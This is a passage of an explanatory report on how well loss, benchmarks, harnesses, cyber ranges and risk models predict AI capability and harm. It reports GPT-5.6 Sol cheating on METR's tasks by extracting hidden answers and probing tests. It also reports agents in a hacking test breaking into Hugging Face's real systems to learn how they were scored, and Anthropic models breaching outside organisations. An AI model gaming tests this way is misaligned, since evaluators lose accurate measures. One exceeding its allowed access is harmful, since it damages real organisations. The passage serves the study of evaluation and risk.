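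In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text. The models came from six families and differed in training data and post-training. The rank correlation between loss and scores on six hard benchmarks averaged only 0.36, whereas the five-link example assumed 0.9 between loss and benchmarked skill. Measures based on how well each model predicted worked solutions to the benchmark problems, written by three leading open models, reached 0.81. The 0.36 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 18 models. The study is also a hard test of loss as a predictor, because Patel and colleagues measured the loss of finished models, and post-training changes what a model is good at.

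They also tried to forecast a single model's progress. From early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they predicted accuracy on ten benchmarks after about 18 times more training. The typical error was 5.9 percentage points using loss and 5.5 using compute alone. Loss is one causal step closer to abilities than compute, but using it did not make these forecasts more precise. However, this is one model and the benchmarks are fairly easy.

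### Turning loss into a limit on compute

Epoch AI's "direct approach" is an attempt to estimate how low loss must fall before a model can do a particular job. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (M. Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the approach, which assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled human's, the model is at least as competent as that human.

The excess loss, $L-E$, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of human text. It is also the average amount of evidence, in nats, that an ideal judge gains from each token about whether a human or the model wrote it. A judge who starts with no opinion needs about 1.76 nats on average to become 90 percent sure. Human judges are slower than ideal ones by some factor $s$. The number of tokens a human judge needs, which Barnett and Besiroglu call the model's "k-performance",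 is therefore roughly

$$k\approx\frac{1.76\,s}{L-E}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that scientific papers average about 5,600 tokens, and the median of its range for $s$ is 53. With these values, a model would need an excess loss of $1.76 \times 53 / 5{,}600$, or about 0.017 nats, to write papers that could pass as human. If a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP has an excess of 0.25, the excess must shrink 15-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of it, so this takes about 46 million times as much compute, or roughly $5 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, an Alignment Forum page about the same idea, gives a central estimate of $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, for transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did).

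The compute estimate is very sensitive to $k$ and $s$. Because loss falls so slowly, the compute needed grows with about the 6.5th power of $k$, so a tenfold error in $k$ changes the estimate by a factor of about 3 million. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for $k$ is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the estimate over 13 orders of magnitude. The ranges for $k$ and $s$ both came from polls of Epoch AI's own staff. When Epoch AI combined the method with 2023 trends in spending, chips and algorithms, the median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2084.

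Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. They proposed applying it to games such as chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to master them. The formula also extrapolates far beyond the training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, and it needs an accurate value of $E$, the constant that Lourie and colleagues found hard to estimate from small models.

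Even a perfect version of the direct approach would give only an upper bound on the compute needed for an ability. A model may become competent long before its work is indistinguishable from an expert's, just as a system can be superb at Go without playing like a human. Other methods may also reach the same ability with less compute, as reasoning training already has for mathematics and science questions. A regulator who wants to know how large a training run can be before it needs watching needs a lower bound, the least compute at which the ability could appear.

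## How well do benchmark scores predict what a deployed system can do?

Once a model exists, testers can give it tasks and see what it gets right, instead of inferring its abilities from loss. But any single benchmark is informative only for a while. Weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100 percent, and the best models often move from the first group to the second within months. Many pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

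### One scale from 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues dealt with both problems when they built the capability scale behind their estimate of algorithmic progress. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ depends on three numbers:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is larger when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, GPT-4o would score 39 percent and GPT-5 79 percent. On an easier one with difficulty 0 and slope 4, both would score over 99.9 percent, and nobody could tell them apart by their scores.

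A fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores best match the 1,324 real ones. Models that attempted both an old benchmark and a new one let the program compare the two benchmarks' difficulty. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method in different units, which Epoch AI chose so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

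Ho and colleagues then compared their scale with a measurement that is closer to real work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best fit, in minutes, was

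$$\text{time horizon}\approx\exp(3.69\,C_m-4.58),$$

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

The combined scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. At 0.85, the forecast error is 39 percent as large as the error from guessing the average. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared too few models with METR's data for a comparison. The other 18 had a median $R^2$ of 0.62, which leaves 62 percent of the error. GPQA Diamond alone reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had a negative $R^2$, so using it was worse than guessing the average.

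The 0.85 correlation probably overstates how well the scale predicts time horizon. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks rise when the models span many years. METR's data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Someone who needs a warning usually wants to compare this month's model with last month's, which is much harder. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the 0.2 units separating their ten best models correspond to only a factor of two in time horizon. Time horizon is also a test result itself, with its own errors.

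A single number also doesn't show what kind of ability a model has. The scale's predictions for SWE-bench Verified were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI notes that a specialised model can have a low index even if it is very capable in its field, and calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A regulator worried about hacking would do better with the cybersecurity index than with the general one.

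Ho and colleagues also tried to use the scale as an alarm for sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of simulated histories without any acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just under their threshold of two. They recommend using the alarm only to prompt further investigation.

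### Two coding tests with broken questions

A combined scale inherits the errors of its benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, most often because the hidden tests required details the bug report never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name.

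That comes to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no honest fix could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent. The remaining failures were therefore weak evidence of what the best models could not do.

Leaked answers also raised scores on the benchmark. Its problems and solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them contained information about a later version of the software. Nobody knows how much the leaked answers raised scores or how much the flawed tests lowered them.

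OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review that combined AI agents with human judgement put the number at 200, and a separate team of engineers put it at 249. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

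OpenAI has a commercial interest in which coding tests people use, but others had found similar problems. An outside audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15 to 24 percent of the cases unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Anyone watching SWE-Bench Pro for signs of rapid progress would have seen scores rise 57 points in eight months without knowing how much of the rise was real.

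Benchmarks outside coding have these faults too. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead decision-makers. All 26 had significant weaknesses in at least one respect, though the ratings depend on expert judgement.

### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

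With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. It scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning switched off, so the harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did.

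Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 7.8 came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had published the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the rise is still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with two settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The official harness had deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest moves when the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but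 ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similar effect.

Both harnesses are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats every company's model alike, while the Provider Adapter is better for estimating deployed capability because it is closer to what customers use. In July, an outsider with only the official result would have underestimated the system on sale by a factor of about three. It is hard to infer performance on ordinary work from either score, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

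### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests would check.

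| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If Ho and colleagues' formula still held at this level, that gap would equal 0.86 units of capability, or about 19 months of progress at the frontier. Discarding the cheating attempts was not a neutral choice, because it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

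METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Instead of its own direct measurement, it had to rely on less direct evidence: the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. From these it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

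How evaluators should count cheating on a benchmark depends on what they are trying to predict. Stealing the answer to a programming task is no evidence that a model could do the programming. But if the worry is hacking, a model that finds and exploits a bug in the testers' software has demonstrated a small version of the dangerous ability.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests that look more like the harm it wants to prevent. Until 2026, most of its published hacking results came from short challenges that each test one skill. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, put success on apprentice-level tasks at about 50 percent, up from under 9 percent in 2023. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first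 time, and the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert tasks, according to AISI. The Decoder reports a score of about 93 percent on the easier practitioner tasks. Both scores are for runs with a budget of up to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, which isolated challenges can't test.

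AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 14 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model works through an agent with standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and it gets partial credit for nine milestones.

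Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The model did better with more computing power, so the result depended partly on how much it was given. Bowley objects that the model started inside the network, which had no active monitoring or defensive tools.

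AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. The model had to obtain the password hash of an administrator in the research part of the network, and AISI gave it no hints. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Simulated network | Result | Median run |
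|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successful attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early.

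AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but models still improved faster than expected. AISI's specialists have early access to models and detailed scores, so their forecasting failure is strong evidence that benchmark results are a poor guide to when models will gain more realistic abilities.

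Other hacking benchmarks did not show the size of the jump either. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on ExploitBench and 30.3 percent on ExploitGym, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and 42.4 percent. Both benchmarks correctly showed improvement, but nobody could have predicted from a 12-point gain on ExploitGym that models would go from never succeeding on Zero Energy to always succeeding.

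Small gains in per-step reliability can greatly raise the rate at which a model completes a long attack, as with the ten-digit answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about sudden abilities. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability 0.9 and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 3 percent of the time. At 0.963 it finishes 30 percent of the time, as Mythos Preview did, and at 0.99 it finishes 72 percent. If all steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30 percent of its attempts would average about 18 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so the harder steps may come late in the attack, though ten attempts are weak evidence for this.

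Zero Energy differs in several ways from a deployed system attacking a real company. AISI had disabled safeguards that the public versions of the models have. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A router configuration error also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

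Other choices made the test an underestimate of what the models can do. AISI acknowledged that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it described as a minimum.

### How far behind can the tests be?

In the detection model of Bova and colleagues, an AI model's estimated danger is the most severe danger that any test has detected. This is a lower bound, because the AI model may have a more dangerous ability that no test has drawn out.

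In their example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold of concern is 5, and AI models advance by one unit per period. One group of testers has four times the sensitivity of another. The better group notices the crossing 0.5 periods late on average, and the weaker group 1.5 periods late. The chance that testers never notice it is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{5}^{10} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r$ is the sensitivity at each level. The published results fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. At 0.5, the chance of a complete miss is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8 percent.

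Now suppose nobody has built good tests for dangers above 6, and sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The better testers still miss the crossing only about 9 percent of the time, because they have good tests just above the threshold. The weaker group's chance of a miss rises to 40 percent. If the threshold lies well past the point where the good tests end, the chance of a miss exceeds 80 percent for both groups. Testing only far above the threshold can eventually catch the crossing, but the delay is longer, and until then the testers have little idea how close the models are.

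AISI built Zero Energy to be ahead of the best models' abilities, which is why it could distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from Astra. Both Astra models have now solved every completed run, so AISI will need a harder network to distinguish them from a stronger model. It plans a version with better isolation and starting positions both outside and inside the network. AISI published its results almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, though OpenAI had already rated the model critical for cybersecurity.

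Benchmarks can also have zero sensitivity to dangers that nobody has thought to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent covered only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. Only 34 percent explicitly stated which risks they covered.

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives, and the cases from 2026 show that this is optimistic. A weak harness or a small budget makes a score too low, which delays the warning. Leaked answers and unnoticed cheating make it too high, so it is no longer a lower bound on capability. It is unclear whether the router error in Zero Energy changed the outcome, because AISI has not yet published results from a corrected version.

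Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests for dangers just beyond current models and tests for much more severe ones. They expect competition to make this harder, because developers in a race have less time to test and more reason to explain away a bad result. A developer close to a deadline may dismiss an early positive result as a false alarm and then put its remaining effort into defending that decision. It could easily find arguments in the disputes over SWE-bench, ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

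## How well does a measured capability predict real-world harm?

Suppose testers settle every dispute about a hacking test and agree that a model can take over a well-defended company network. So far nobody has lost any money. Someone who wants to attack still has to get hold of the model, the attack has to work against a real victim, and the victim has to suffer a loss. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies these conditions together:

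$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse}).$$

The last term covers both whether the misuse succeeds and whether damage follows.

A capability test mainly informs the first term, the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. If a forecaster puts that probability at 0.5 and a test then confirms the ability, the term rises to 1 and the estimated probability of harm doubles. But if two forecasters disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of misuse, and by another factor of ten about the probability that misuse leads to harm, their estimates can still differ by a factor of 100 even after a perfect test.

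Realistic tests such as AISI's simulated networks provide some evidence about whether an attack would succeed, although nobody was defending those networks. No capability test measures how many people want to attack, how often they would try, how well their victims have prepared or how much harm a successful attack would cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore treats a capability score as one input to a risk estimate. Misuse is especially poorly understood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating it are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

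### Nine models of cybercrime

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have tried to estimate the factors that tests leave out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each one calculates yearly damage as

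$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

One of the nine covers ransomware gangs that steal and encrypt the files of small and medium-sized companies, then demand money. Murray and colleagues estimate that without help from AI, ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That comes to $102 million a year. The success rate is low because an attack has to get through nine steps, each of which works between about 50 and 90 percent of the time. Roughly 80 percent of the damage is the cost of recovery, which depends on things like the victim's backups, and the rest is ransom.

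To connect these factors to AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders for finding them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and selected a few. For each one, they asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI system able to do that task and every easier one, and to estimate how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, and so on. Anyone can then use these estimates to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of yearly damage.

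The conversion is crude. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from a system that had found the flaws in five of 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the method credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

Some factors had no suitable benchmark. The researchers linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because it includes cryptography problems, and strong encryption gives a gang more leverage. They concede that the size of a ransom may be unrelated to either benchmark.

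Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made estimates for the ransomware model. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the results and estimated again. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates per round, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too long, so the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different specialities, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

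The human experts spent much of their discussion on obstacles that have little to do with hacking skill. Some argued that the hardest part of ransomware is getting an established operation to accept you as a partner. LockBit, once the most active of these operations, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought gangs might avoid making more attacks because these would attract attention. Whether a victim pays also depends partly on company policy. An AI system could solve every task in both benchmarks without reducing any of these obstacles.

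### What remains uncertain after the test

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. They first fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor. A program then picked an expert at random, drew one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get a figure for yearly damage. It repeated this many times to show the spread of results. Because each run used only one expert's distributions, one expert's high estimate of the number of gangs was never multiplied by another's low estimate of their success.

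The table gives the results of 100,000 draws for the ransomware model. They come from the simulated experts and assume that attackers have AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
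| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Ransom per success | $0.19 million | $0.63 million | $1.14 million | 6 |
| Total damage per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

(The "most likely" values are the peaks of lopsided distributions, so they can't be compared with the baseline figures, which are best guesses multiplied together.)

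The benchmark results are fixed in this simulation, so the 199-fold range is the uncertainty that remains after testing. A rough calculation shows how much a better test could reduce it. If the factors are independent, the squares of the logarithms of their ranges add up, as variances do. Combining the ranges for gangs, attempts, success and recovery cost this way gives about 200, close to the simulated figure. Now suppose a perfect test also fixed the probability of success. The range would still be

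$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 16)^2+(\ln 8)^2+(\ln 7)^2}\approx 50.$$

This supports the earlier guess that much of the noise enters late in the causal chain, though expert opinion is weaker evidence than past cases would be.

For an AI system that can solve all the tasks in both benchmarks, the estimated damage ranges from $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million. That is roughly double the most likely damage for the best systems of late 2025, a small difference compared with the uncertainty at either level, which is about a hundredfold or more. The doubling may be more reliable than either total, because uncertainties such as the number of gangs affect both totals. Murray and colleagues recommend using the results for comparisons and warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

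Even the comparisons can go wrong. In two of the nine models, those of ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to AI.

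The human experts' estimates of quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the variation in quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. But experts also have little evidence about the hardest tasks, because nobody has yet seen what criminals do with an AI system that can solve them. A warning based on these estimates would therefore be least precise for the most capable models.

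Individual probabilities are also uncertain. In the table, the probability of success has the widest relative range of any factor, because doubt about each step of an attack compounds. For getting into the network alone, the simulated experts' range is 18 to 93 percent.

The real uncertainty is probably wider than 199-fold. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and in some cases the human estimates of the increase in damage were more than ten times higher. The simulation also describes average yearly damage, so the damage in any particular year would vary more. However, all nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders don't adapt, so they may overstate the damage from an AI system with good safeguards.

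### Novices in a biology laboratory

A controlled trial can replace some of this guesswork by measuring what people achieve with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

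The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. One more success in the language model group would have made the rates almost equal.

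The trial had too few successes to show precisely how much models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, while experts and skilled forecasters in a separate survey predicted 12 and 27 percent. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the model group would have succeeded instead of four, so the forecasters greatly underestimated how hard the work was. However, their prediction that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25 falls inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't refute their view of how much models help.

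Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group took about six fewer days. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

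Leading models had already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, yet they helped participants less in the laboratory than those scores suggested. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without models increasingly believed that models would have helped.

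*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that involved no laboratory work. It recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds, and drew their tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Such a study can show whether novices get good answers from a model, but not whether they could use those answers in a laboratory.

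The laboratory trial also goes out of date quickly as a warning. Its participants mostly used models from before GPT-5, which became available only in the trial's last weeks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, since more practised users or better software could get more out of the same models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

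Uplift in a laboratory is several steps from an attack. The trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite work by Righetti that tries to bridge this gap by estimating how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if, for example, ten percentage points more science students could make a virus as complex as influenza. That estimate also depends on how many people would want to make a dangerous virus, which the trial did not measure.

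### Harm during testing

Harm can also happen during testing, rather than after a model is released and misused. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on AI agents when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including one it used only internally, had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

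No criminal had to obtain these models, so the misuse term in the formula doesn't apply. All nine of SaferAI's risk models start with a human attacker, so none of them covers this pathway. The harm began during the test that should have provided the warning, so the test's result could not have given any lead time. Indicators further upstream, such as training compute, could still have given some. A smaller, better-isolated test could also have shown the ability before OpenAI ran the large one.

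The incidents show that the risk from a model can start before its release, though they don't show that harm usually occurs then. Safeguards on the public version, such as refusing hacking requests, don't reduce the risk from tests that run without them.

### Counting harm after the event

Counting actual harm avoids the uncertainty about what a test result means. A ransomware attack has a victim, a date and a cost, so it is specific evidence of the kind of damage AI could do. But harm can be counted only after it happens, and sometimes the count comes much later. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July concerned tests that went back to April. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had been running the test.

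Harm is delayed further when one criminal sells to another. Some criminals specialise in stealing and selling passwords, and most of the damage happens only when a buyer uses them, possibly for a crime the thief knows nothing about. Murray and colleagues could model the theft in some detail but had to make rough assumptions about what the buyers do.

Harm counts are also incomplete. They omit failed attempts that criminals conceal, attacks that victims hide to protect their reputations, and attacks that nobody notices. Without counting failed attempts, we can't tell whether a rise in successful attacks means attackers are getting better or just trying more often.

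Sources disagree widely about how much ransomware victims pay and how often. The security company CrowdStrike put the average ransom payment in 2024 at $2.73 million, while Coveware, which handles ransomware cases, put the average in early 2025 at about $550,000. Coveware and the data company Chainalysis report that about 30 percent of victims pay, but a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56 percent paid and got their data back. Sophos may have asked companies about their worst incidents, which would raise its figures.

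Ransomware figures also swing from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. In Sophos's surveys, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year. After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, the average payment to its partners fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. If AI had doubled the damage from ransomware over the same period, the increase would be hard to see in these figures.

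Attributing harm to AI requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The biology trial had a control group for this comparison, but real-world incidents don't. Even when investigators find that a gang used a language model, the gang might have succeeded without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that very little data exists on harm directly linked to AI, which makes it hard to check their risk models against reality.

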